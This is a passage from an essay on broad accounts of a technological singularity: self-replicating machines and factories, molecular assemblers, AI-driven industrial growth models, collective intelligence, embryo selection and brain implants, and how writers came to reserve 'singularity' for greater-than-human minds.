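In the late 1940s von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, describes his answer. The machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and carries a tape of instructions. It picks up a part, throws it back if it is not the one the tape specifies, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine with a blank tape. Then it copies its own tape onto the blank one and switches the new machine on. The machine first follows the tape and then duplicates it, as cells do with DNA, so the tape never has to describe itself. This answers the objection that the machine would have to contain a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever.

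This process does not require the machine to understand what it is doing. At Ulam's suggestion, von Neumann also worked out a mathematical version on an infinite grid of squares, where each square has 29 possible states and changes according to its neighbours. He proved that a pattern on this grid can work as a general-purpose computer and build a copy of itself.

The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible, but it leaves the engineering problem unsolved because it assumes a supply of ready-made parts. If those parts are complex enough, copying becomes trivial. For example, a robot that only has to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot has technically reproduced. A useful replicator has to start from inputs much closer to rock and sunlight.

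### Why reinvested output grows exponentially

No single machine has to copy itself, as long as all the machines together can. Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, shows how fast a whole economy could do this. Sandberg writes the model with two matrices, or tables of numbers. A lists what each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the ore and coal in a ton of steel. B lists the buildings and equipment it needs per unit of yearly output. If X(t) is the output of every industry in year t, the amount left for consumers is

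Y(t) = X(t) − AX(t) − B[X(t+1) − X(t)]

The last term is the new equipment for next year's larger output. If consumers get nothing, Y is zero and

X(t+1) = [I + B⁻¹(I − A)]X(t)

where I is the matrix equivalent of the number 1. (Sandberg's printed version has a minus sign where this one has a plus, which looks like a slip.) The same matrix multiplies output every year, so growth is exponential. For one particular mix of industries, all of them grow at the same rate, and no other mix can sustain a faster one. This rate depends only on A and B, which means only on the technology.

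To simplify the formula, suppose there is a single industry, in which making $1 of machines uses up $a of them and $1 of yearly output requires $b of machines. Output then grows by (1 − a)/b a year. If a and b are both 0.5, the growth rate is 100%, so the machines double every year. If their owners reinvest only a share s of the surplus, the rate falls to s(1 − a)/b, but growth is still exponential.

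Copying alone therefore gives a feedback exponent φ of 1, which produces exponential growth but no finite-time singularity. Even so, growth with a one-year doubling time would be about a thousandfold in ten years.

| Years | Growth if output doubles every year | A 100-ton factory becomes | Growth if output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 102,000 tons | 32-fold |
| 20 | 1.05 million-fold | 105 million tons | 1,024-fold |
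| 30 | 1.07 billion-fold | 107 billion tons | 32,768-fold |

The world economy could not double every year for three decades. After about thirteen doublings at today's efficiency, it would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A small self-replicating factory could double many more times before reaching that limit.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of essays, applies the model to American data for 398 industries, allowing for equipment that wears out. If labour were free and all output went into growth, the economy could double in 1.1 years. Binder's shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), explains that the real economy takes decades to double because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and there would be nobody to staff the extra factories.

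Binder finds that this maximum rate has more than halved since 1947, despite technical progress, because firms replaced workers with machines and now need more machinery for each unit of output. Technology that makes workers more productive can therefore make an economy slower at copying itself.

### A factory on the Moon and machines in the desert

Freitas and Gilbreath's team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon, about as much as four Apollo missions could have landed there. Robots would melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor 120 metres across. Other robots would dig up soil for a chemical plant to separate into elements. A second section would turn the elements into parts, and a third would assemble them. Solar cells on a canopy overhead would supply 1.7 megawatts. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for a copy.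 The team chose the mass and the copying time as trial values, then estimated the mass of each part and got a total of 63 to 146 tons.

The study forecasts an output of about a million tons a year after 10 working years and 4 billion after 18, which is roughly the industrial output of all humanity. Each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory has to stop during the two-week lunar night. The forecast assumes that all the existing factories work together on each new one, so that it starts contributing sooner. Output then grows about 2.7-fold per working year, like continuously compounded interest, instead of doubling.

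| Working years | Calendar years | Tons per year, simple doubling | Tons per year, factories working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13.1 million | 3.7 billion |

The team estimated that a description of the whole factory would take up 272 billion bits, which now fits on a memory card. It also allowed for people to run the factory by remote control from Earth or to live in it, so replication did not depend on a machine that could think.

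The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed something similar for deserts on Earth in 1995. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes their design as a colony of specialised machines, called auxons, that needs only soil, air and sunlight. The auxons would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on an electrified grid of ceramic track, with about one for every 10 square metres. According to *Robot, Build Thyself* (Bass, 1995), some would scrape an inch of dirt off the desert floor and others would carry it to ovens. The ovens would use carbon and temperatures of up to 2,300 °C to separate out the ten most common elements, and more auxons would turn these into solar panels, track and new auxons.

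Lackner and Wendt expected the colony to double every three to six months. At that rate, a thousand auxons on one hectare would grow to cover 10,000 square kilometres in five to ten years. People could then switch the colony from growing to producing energy or fresh water. Freitas and Merkle note that the ovens could leak hydrogen, which might explode, and that Lackner and Wendt did not specify which elements the auxons would contain.

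### The last few per cent

That second gap concerns closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a system can make. In earlier studies of factories in space, closure had reached 90% to 96%. The rest, nicknamed "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. These were light but hard to make, such as microchips and ball bearings.

A gap of 4% can make the factory's growth linear instead of exponential. Each 100-ton copy needs 4 tons of imports, so a thousand copies need 4,000 tons. If rockets can deliver only a fixed tonnage each year, the factory can add at most 25 times that tonnage each year, however large it has grown.

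The last few per cent are the hardest because they contain the rarest materials. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated how much soil a factory must process per kilogram of product. For each element, this is its share of the product divided by its share of the soil and by the fraction the plant recovers, which they took to be 93%. Lunar soil is about 13% iron, so a machine that is half iron needs 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. The soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so a machine with 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms. If the plant can extract every element from the same soil, the element that requires the most soil determines the total.

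| What the factory is made of | Elements | Soil per kilogram of product, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of materials used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| The average mix of non-fuel resources people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil are enough for 90% closure. The team therefore aimed for full closure by designing the factory to do without most rare elements. Freitas and Merkle report that the seed included a 7-ton chip plant. That was optimistic even for the simpler chips of 1980, and a single machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than the whole seed.

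Parts cause a similar problem. A machine that makes bearings has parts of its own, and some of those need further machines. If each kind of part requires r new kinds on average, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the starting number, which is ten times when r is 0.9 and a hundred times when r is 0.99. When r reaches 1, the total grows without limit. The total must be finite in practice, because the world economy makes all its own machines. But Freitas and Gilbreath concede that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

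### Drexler's assemblers

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought the best replicators would be extremely small. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* describes "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in place and bond them where the instructions required. They could build almost any stable structure atom by atom, including more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be 68 billion of them, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though they would run out of chemicals long before then.

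Small machines have an advantage in speed because an arm one-fifth as long, moving at the same speed, crosses its own length in a fifth of the time. An engineer who commented on Binder's essays estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year. Running it day and night and shrinking everything fivefold, among other changes, lowered the estimate to about five weeks. Some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, doesn't improve with shrinking, according to the engineer. The speed advantage also decreases when tiny machines pile up, because only the outside of the heap can take in material and get rid of heat.

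Some writers called the arrival of assemblers a singularity in its own right, partly because assemblers would copy themselves so quickly and partly because the technology would be so general. Once one assembler worked, almost any product would need only a design, energy and cheap raw materials, so medicine, industry and weapons might all change within a few years. But Vinge would not use the word for technological abundance without greater-than-human minds.

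Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He said a machine would need to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that the "fingers" required would not fit into so small a space and would stick to the atoms. Drexler replied, in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in 2003, that assemblers would not need such fingers. They would only have to bring the right molecules together in the right position, and the molecules would then react through ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that build proteins, already assemble molecules by following genetic instructions.

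Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that nothing in biology can make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler envisioned dry machinery that works differently from enzymes. Smalley doubted that pushing molecules together would produce the intended reactions, except in a few special cases.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his designs did not rely on them and researchers had already used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond single molecules to single atoms. But Smalley was right that ribosomes are poor evidence for a machine that can build nearly anything. Researchers do not yet know how many useful reactions such a machine could perform, or how reliably. If it misplaced one atom in a million, a copy with a billion atoms would have a thousand defects. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could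 yet predict the range of reactions, the speed or the error rate.

Freitas and Merkle report that Zyvex won a $25 million federal contract in 2001 to develop prototype assemblers, starting at a much larger scale than Drexler's. Zyvex planned for one robotic arm to assemble others, which would assemble still more. The project did not produce a molecular assembler. As of 2026, atomically precise manufacturing is still a laboratory technique. Researchers can place individual phosphorus atoms in silicon to make small quantum processors, but they work on a few atoms at a time, with equipment that fills a room and cannot copy itself. Binder's 2026 estimates for existing technology exclude assemblers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) includes them, but only as the last of three stages.

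### The industrial explosion

In what they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how AI could expand industry in stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through cameras and advising each one. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a one-off gain of roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and networks of factories make all the parts for more robots and factories. Nanotechnology then becomes the main way of making things, because smaller things are faster to build.

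They estimate in two ways how long the robot factories' first doubling would take. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could produce that much capital again in about two years, or perhaps one if AI ran the factories better. (The note has billions instead of trillions, clearly by mistake.) The second estimate assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Adding the time and money needed to build new factories brings this estimate to about a year as well.

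Binder's calculation is more thorough, since it includes the mines, power stations and everything else that factories depend on. The results are similar.

| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The world's stock of robots, most recently | 6 years |
| Automated American economy, with some output for consumers (Binder) | 2.2 years |
| The same, with all output reinvested (Binder) | 1.2 years |
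| Robot factories at first (Davidson and Hadshar) | About 1 year |
| Automated economy with production methods chosen for cheap labour (Binder) | 4 to 8 months |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks |
| Fruit flies in good conditions | Days |

Davidson and Hadshar use the animals to argue that robots could eventually double in days or weeks. That would require better technology as well as more robots. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect the robots' growth rate to double after their number has doubled one to five times. If it takes d doublings, the feedback exponent φ is 1 + 1/d. If d = 3 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three would take 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into less than five years. This account therefore contains a finite-time singularity, caused by learning rather than copying.

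The limits on growth matter more here than the equation. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. That leaves room for thirty doublings, enough to cut the doubling time to a few hours in their middle case. But robots also need mines, power stations and factories, which already exist in huge numbers. Total energy use could grow only about 500-fold, or nine doublings, before reaching the same 5%. With d = 3, the doubling time would fall from a year to six or seven weeks. Davidson and Hadshar warn that other kinds of equipment might improve more slowly than robots.

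Construction time is another brake. In Binder's simplest model, the growth rate g satisfies

g = k·e^(−gL)

where k is the growth rate without delays and L is the time between making materials and using the finished factory. If L is half a year, raising k twentyfold, from 0.8 to 16 a year, shortens the doubling time only from 14 months to 11 weeks. An economy that doubles in days would have to finish its factories in days as well.

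Most of this account relies on AI that can do human work. In the first stage, the entire tenfold gain comes from directing existing workers better. In the second, AI provides labour, the one input that the present economy cannot manufacture. Physical replication explains why growth would continue once labour was no longer scarce, and how fast. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) similarly distinguishes machines that copy themselves from machines that improve themselves, and finds that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

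Binder calls the AI in question artificial general intelligence, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion. Their version would therefore be a broad account of the singularity only if much simpler machines could run the factories.

### Cells and supply chains

Living cells are the best evidence that self-replicating machines could transform the world without human-like intelligence. Bacteria have no brains, yet some double within hours. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight began to fill the air with oxygen, which transformed the planet. People can also engineer simple replicators to make specific products, as they have done for decades with bacteria that make human insulin.

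Fruit flies and rats are weaker evidence, because they eat food that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's machine used ready-made parts. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, is a fairer comparison. It grows from sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals and can still double in two or three days, which shows that high closure is compatible with fast copying.

Duckweed only has to make more duckweed, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that useful industrial growth requires replicators that can make the machines that make everything else. They doubt that anything as simple as a bacterium could do this. Cells can make all their own parts because they use a small set of chemical elements and reactions, which is also why they can't make steel.

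Even a small workshop is hard to run without people. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes a 50-kilogram machine shop in which a robot replaces the machinist. A commenter with experience of such work objects that the AI running the shop is the part that matters. So far, it has taken a person to change worn cutting tools and clear away tangles of metal shavings.

Supply chains multiply such problems. In a discussion of Binder's first essay, one reader expected advanced chips to be the bottleneck because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, so the economy could invest more in them, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. This seems a serious weakness of the method, because a table of 398 industries records how many dollars of electronics a factory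 needs but not whether an irreplaceable machine comes from a single supplier.

Binder's fourth essay finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck among the sectors in the tables. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about eleven months to eighteen, not counting construction delays. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, accepted that these analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible, but thought they reveal very little about how likely it is. This objection is fair, since the input-output model gives the highest rate an economy could sustain and assumes that somebody wants to reinvest the output.

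Simple replicators look most plausible for a few bulk products. A desert colony that made only solar panels, track and auxons could import its chips, as long as the chip industry kept up. People could also supply the judgement the machines lack. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese plant, planned for late 1980, in which robots would make other robots under 100 human supervisors. Within five years, it was to have 200 staff, less than a tenth of the number in an ordinary factory with the same output. Such automation lets a fixed workforce produce about ten times as much, which is a little over three doublings. Each further doubling would require halving the number of supervisors per factory.

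## Networks of people and enhanced human minds

In a highly automated factory, growth eventually depends on how much each human supervisor can oversee. One way to relax that limit is to make people more capable, by connecting them better or by improving their brains. Vinge thought that either could lead to a singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise. One is a superhuman computer that is "awake", and the other three start from people:

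- A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge called this approach intelligence amplification and expected it to be much easier than AI, because the hardest problems in making a mind are already solved in humans. In 1993, Vinge wrote that the internet was developing fastest and might bring about the singularity first.

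### How separate units become one

Biology offers a precedent for many units becoming a single larger one. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called such a change a metasystem transition. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, Turchin and Cliff Joslyn define it as copying any system S, possibly with variations, and uniting the copies in a larger system S′ that has a new mechanism for controlling them. S′ is called a metasystem.

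The classic example is multicellular life. Cells that could survive alone began to live in colonies, perhaps like those of the alga *Volvox*, in which the descendants of one cell stay together. At first the only control was whatever held the cells together. Later the cells specialised and formed tissues and organs, and hormones and nerves came to control the whole body. In Turchin's view, the formation of human society was another such transition, and a future one might bring people under a further level of control.

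The definition of a metasystem transition is very loose. An army of conscripts meets it, and so does Fortran, an early programming language, because it added a level of control above the computer's own instructions. Such a transition therefore needn't be a singularity. Sandberg calls the model largely qualitative because it can't describe a transition without a detailed account of how the parts behave. It is also unclear whether similar conditions would always produce the same form of organisation.

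### Heylighen's global brain

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that competition leads society to do ever more with less, because a tool or firm that achieves more with the same effort tends to drive out its rivals. This frees time and money for research and makes new ideas easier to test and share.

But closer connections also create more conflict, so people need to coordinate. Heylighen thinks much of this coordination can happen without a plan. When an animal pushes through tall grass, others follow its track because it is easier, and eventually a path forms. Biologists call this stigmergy, cooperation through traces that individuals leave in a shared medium. Wikipedia works in much the same way, since most of its contributors never meet and respond only to changes in the text. Google's search engine treats links between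 pages as traces and uses them to rank the pages.

Each improvement speeds up the next because people can find a solution in the medium, use it and improve on it. Some solutions improve the medium itself, so later ones spread faster. Heylighen compares the strengthening of well-used paths to learning in the brain. He expects the web to become a "global brain" for a superorganism made up of humanity, its technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems.

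Heylighen cites the speed of communication as one example of acceleration. A letter on horseback carried about 0.03 bits a second, the telegraph 3, and optical fibre billions. The first figure is misleading because couriers carried more than one letter. A bag of a thousand letters would have moved about 30 bits a second, ten times the telegraph's rate, so the telegraph's advantage was a shorter delay.

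For the mathematics, Heylighen borrows a model from Korotayev and colleagues. N is population and T is the productivity of technology:

N′ = a(bT − N)N and T′ = cNT

The Earth can support bT people, where T is the level of technology. Technology grows at a percentage rate of cN, where N is the population. If the population stays close to bT, it grows at the same percentage rate, so N′ is about cN². This is the same hyperbolic growth as in Kremer's model, and it ended when birth rates fell.

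Heylighen replies that the feedback may have moved from the number of people to what each person can do. Biologists distinguish species that have many short-lived offspring from species that have a few and invest heavily in each. Heylighen argues that the second strategy works better as life becomes safer. Parents have fewer children, but the children are healthier, better educated and more likely to innovate.

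The reply explains smaller families reasonably well, but it doesn't necessarily restore the singularity. If h is the average person's ability to innovate, the second equation becomes T′ = cNhT. If N and h are constant, technology grows exponentially. It diverges if h keeps rising with some power of T, however small. But education and health seem unlikely to improve h without limit, partly because years of schooling are limited by lifespan.

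Heylighen suggests a date of around 2040, based on other people's estimates, but puts little weight on it. He also recognises that the internet moves information far better than it organises it, so an important discovery can be lost among trivial ones. He even argued in *Complexity and Information Overload in Society* (2002) that rising efficiency reduces control.

He expects selection to produce better ways of coordinating. But multicellular bodies evolved through competition among many colonies, whereas there is only one global society. Selection can still act on parts of that society, such as websites and rules, but it favours the ones that spread, which may be good at attracting attention and bad at solving problems.

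### What would make a network intelligent

It is unclear what would show that a network is an intelligence in its own right. Solving problems that no member could solve alone is too weak a test, because by that standard the singularity might have happened thousands of years ago. The economist Robin Hanson points out that groups already understand things and manage systems that no individual could. Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

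*SRG 4*, a reading group's discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, asks whether GDP could measure the intelligence of human groups. GDP would be a poor measure, because output also rises with more workers, machines or fuel.

Intelligence testing suggests a better approach. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, which psychologists take as evidence of a general ability. A network would have a similar general ability if its results on some tasks predicted its results on very different ones, and its members' own abilities didn't explain this.

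Psychologists have measured the intelligence of small groups. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2010 on 699 people in groups of two to five. A single factor explained about 40% of the variation in the groups' results across different tasks, and it was only weakly related to the members' intelligence. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking. But in three studies with 312 people, published in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021 Woolley and other researchers combined 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants. They again found a general factor, and concluded that the way a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill.

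The evidence therefore leans towards some kind of group intelligence, though the size of the effect is disputed. A global brain would be far larger than these groups, which had at most a handful of members, and a singularity would also require a network to become better at improving itself.

### Choosing embryos

Individual minds are easier to measure than networks of people. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, examined what would happen if couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) chose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. They expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and larger ones over several generations. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, gives their estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points.

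A short formula shows what this estimate depends on:

gain = k × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here k is the expected gap between the best embryo and the average one, in standard deviations, which is 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that a genetic score explains. The formula halves R² because only about half of genetic variation occurs among siblings.

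An estimate of 11.5 points requires a polygenic score that explains half of all variation in IQ. Real scores are much less accurate. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* reports that a recent one explains 12% of the variation in general mental ability at age 25. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the accuracy of existing IQ scores at only 4.9%.

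| Share of IQ variation the score explains | Gain from the best of 10 embryos | Gain from the best of 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| 12% | 5.7 points | 9.2 points |
| 4.9% | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |

Choosing from ten times as many embryos increases the gain by less than two-thirds. The middle row is probably too high, because genetic scores tend to work less well among siblings than in the general population. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper limit for ten embryos at about 6 points, even with the best genetic score current methods could produce.

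By 2025 a few American companies were offering to predict the intelligence of embryos, but *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 medical review, describes screening embryos for traits that involve many genes as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models instead of clinical results. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which studied breast cancer risk, advises against using such screening alone in routine care. Differences between embryos were usually modest, and nobody has established the long-term effects on children's health.

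Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection. Laboratories would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and repeat the process. Each round might take six months or less. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New Paper* (2013) suggested that, apart from brain emulation, this might be the only way to enhance intelligence enough to change the prospects for safe AI. According to the online encyclopedia entry *iterated embryo selection*, it could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. The process would also need many donors, because otherwise some of the selection would go toward removing harmful genes exposed by inbreeding.

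### Implants in the brain

A brain implant could work within an adult's lifetime. Vinge thought that an implant carrying even 100 bits a second would greatly help people disabled by a stroke, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million. But the eyes already use that nerve, and adding a fast connection without giving up an existing one would be far harder. Vinge suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming in the embryo.

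Brain implants have made progress, but mostly in restoring lost abilities. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient, who was paralysed, could control a cursor at about 8 bits a second. The same year, researchers at the University of California, Davis, described an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into text with up to 97% accuracy. Neuralink had about 20 people in its trials by January 2026. These devices can transform a patient's life, but healthy people can already type and talk without them.

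Bostrom doubts that implants will lead to superintelligence. As *SRG 4* summarises the argument, surgery carries serious health risks, and implants would find it hard to compete with eyes, ears and hands. The brain is also probably limited by how fast it can think, so more data would not help much. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another is also difficult because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

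### Easy gains and slow generations

If someone could still find a way to make people smarter, those people might then find the next improvement faster. A participant in the *SRG 4* discussion rewrote Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine, and the logic still seems to hold.

Hanson's 1998 objection applies to both versions. The speed of growth depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose an engineer needs a year to become 1% smarter, and each later improvement of 1% takes proportionally less time because the engineer thinks faster. If every improvement is equally hard to find, the times add up to 101 years, after which intelligence is infinite. If each is 1% harder than the last, every improvement takes a year and growth is only exponential. If each is 2% harder, every improvement takes longer than the one before.

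Hanson expects something like the last case, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, but the rise didn't speed up. Computers made engineers more capable but didn't accelerate Moore's law, because chips also became more complicated to design. These examples don't prove that improvements to the brain would follow the same pattern, but I. J. Good's argument gives no reason to expect otherwise.

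Human enhancement is also limited by the time people take to grow up, a limit machines don't share. A child conceived in 2026 would be unlikely to start research before about 2050. If each round of improvement has to wait for the last generation to grow up, rounds are about 25 years apart however clever the researchers become. Infinitely many such rounds can't fit into a finite time, so there is no finite-time singularity. Even at the slower estimate of its growth since 2000, computing power per dollar would double 15 times in those 25 years.

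Iterated embryo selection could fit ten rounds into five years, but the children would still have to grow up. Starting a new group each year could eventually produce enhanced adults every year, but each group would be selected using only what researchers knew when it was conceived. Drugs and implants that worked on adults would avoid this delay, but so far none works well enough.

Slow improvement could still matter a lot. If every child gained 11.5 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise more than ninefold, which might give the world many more outstanding scientists. In Kremer's model, this would raise b, the inventiveness of each person. Technology would grow faster, but the growth rate would not keep rising unless b kept rising too.

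### Between the broad accounts and AI

These accounts are borderline cases among the broad ones. They don't replicate anything human, but Vinge accepts them as routes to a true singularity because they would produce greater-than-human intelligence. The computer scientist Amnon Eden likewise places human enhancement alongside AI. Unlike in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, people would be part of the self-improvement loop.

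How large a part people would play is uncertain. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion argued that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit, even if each AI is weak in some areas. Another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The history of chess supports this reply. Vinge proposed in 1993 that tournaments admit teams of people and computers, and the first notable match of this kind took place in 1998. For some years the best teams could beat the best programs, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds very little.

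## Why many writers reserve the word for greater-than-human minds

Vinge would have called an awakened network or a generation of enhanced people a singularity, but not a population boom, a burst of invention or a desert full of self-replicating machines. Most later writers agree, and some also require the greater mind to be a machine. A few of their reasons, if correct, would show that the broad accounts are false, but the rest show only that those accounts concern a different subject, which doesn't make them wrong.

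### How the meaning narrowed

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, another version of his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This defines it by an effect that many causes could have. But Vinge also calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he writes, people would get only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The remark refers to the biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted a golden age in which progress would end. *The Coming Technological Singularity* notes that Stent had said the arrival of transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset this prediction.

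By 2007, "singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a blog post for his research institute, MIRI. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can date future inventions fairly precisely |
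| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict that future without an equally good mind |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, so intelligence surges far past the human level |

Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another and that only the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the event horizon school because it forecasts what greater minds will do, and the intelligence explosion school because such minds would improve computers much faster than human engineers did.

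These conflicts arise only once smarter minds exist. Without them, extending a curve to 2099 may be unwise, but it contradicts neither of the other schools. The conflicts are therefore no reason to reject an account in which minds stay as they are. Yudkowsky does dismiss one such account, the singularity as an inflexion point, but he does so because it is only a definition, with no premises to argue from and no consequences that would make the moment interesting.

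The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made a similar choice more explicitly in *The Singularity*, which distinguishes three senses of the word. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it means an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence become infinite. This could happen if each machine needed two years of its own time to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The generations would take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Chalmers expects physical limits to prevent this.

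Chalmers then uses the word only in its core sense. This is a choice of topic, since he does not argue that the loose sense describes nothing real. He also sets some of the boundaries by stipulation, counting people with brain implants as artificial systems so that sufficiently intelligent ones can count as greater-than-human AI. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also with the main title *The Singularity*, he treats "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms.

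Other writers preferred different terms. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of what was then called the Singularity Institute, put "intelligence explosion" in the title of their survey of the evidence. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI could well follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired utopian, almost religious overtones. He allowed that past economic growth might persuade some readers that another jump was coming, but thought the case for machine superintelligence did not depend on growth trends.

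In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 volume of essays, Eden, Moor and colleagues treat a text as being about a technological singularity if it involves both acceleration and discontinuity. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), Eden adds superintelligence as a third requirement and explains in a footnote that the earlier definition left it out because it seemed to be implied.

This restriction is partly right, since the introduction to the 2013 volume says that singularity hypotheses concern either artificial minds or posthumans. But the same introduction traces the idea to Henry Adams, who proposed measuring technological progress by how much coal society burned. It also includes Alvin and Heidi Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), which cited the growing output of goods and services. Coal consumption and output can both accelerate without a superintelligence.

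Eden presents as a finding that the three-part definition fits every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century. Johansen and Sornette's forecast of an abrupt change of regime is a counterexample, because it involves no superintelligence. If the forecast is excluded by definition, the claim is no longer a finding.

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the sharpest critics of the intelligence explosion, does not define the singularity solely in terms of machine intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he adopts the open definition from the 2013 volume, in which a singularity hypothesis predicts that the growth of some quantity will accelerate and that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. He examines only one such quantity, the general intelligence of self-improving machines. In a footnote, he sets aside weaker economic versions as contentious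 but worth serious consideration.

Some of his objections also apply to these other versions. He warns that rapid growth often levels off, and gives von Foerster's population curve as one example. But the paper does not try to refute the broad accounts, so readers who cite it against them would need a further argument.

The narrowing probably also reflects who did most of the writing. LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, focuses on the intelligence explosion, according to its wiki, which also lists other meanings of the word. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, a change lasting a decade at most, and practically unforeseeable outcomes. According to AISafety.info, people have used the word inconsistently, and researchers who work on aligning AI with human values no longer use it much.

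### Do human minds set the speed limit?

One reason for setting the broad accounts aside is that every process that depends on people has to wait for them to think, and human brains are not getting faster. If this argument is correct, many of those accounts are false.

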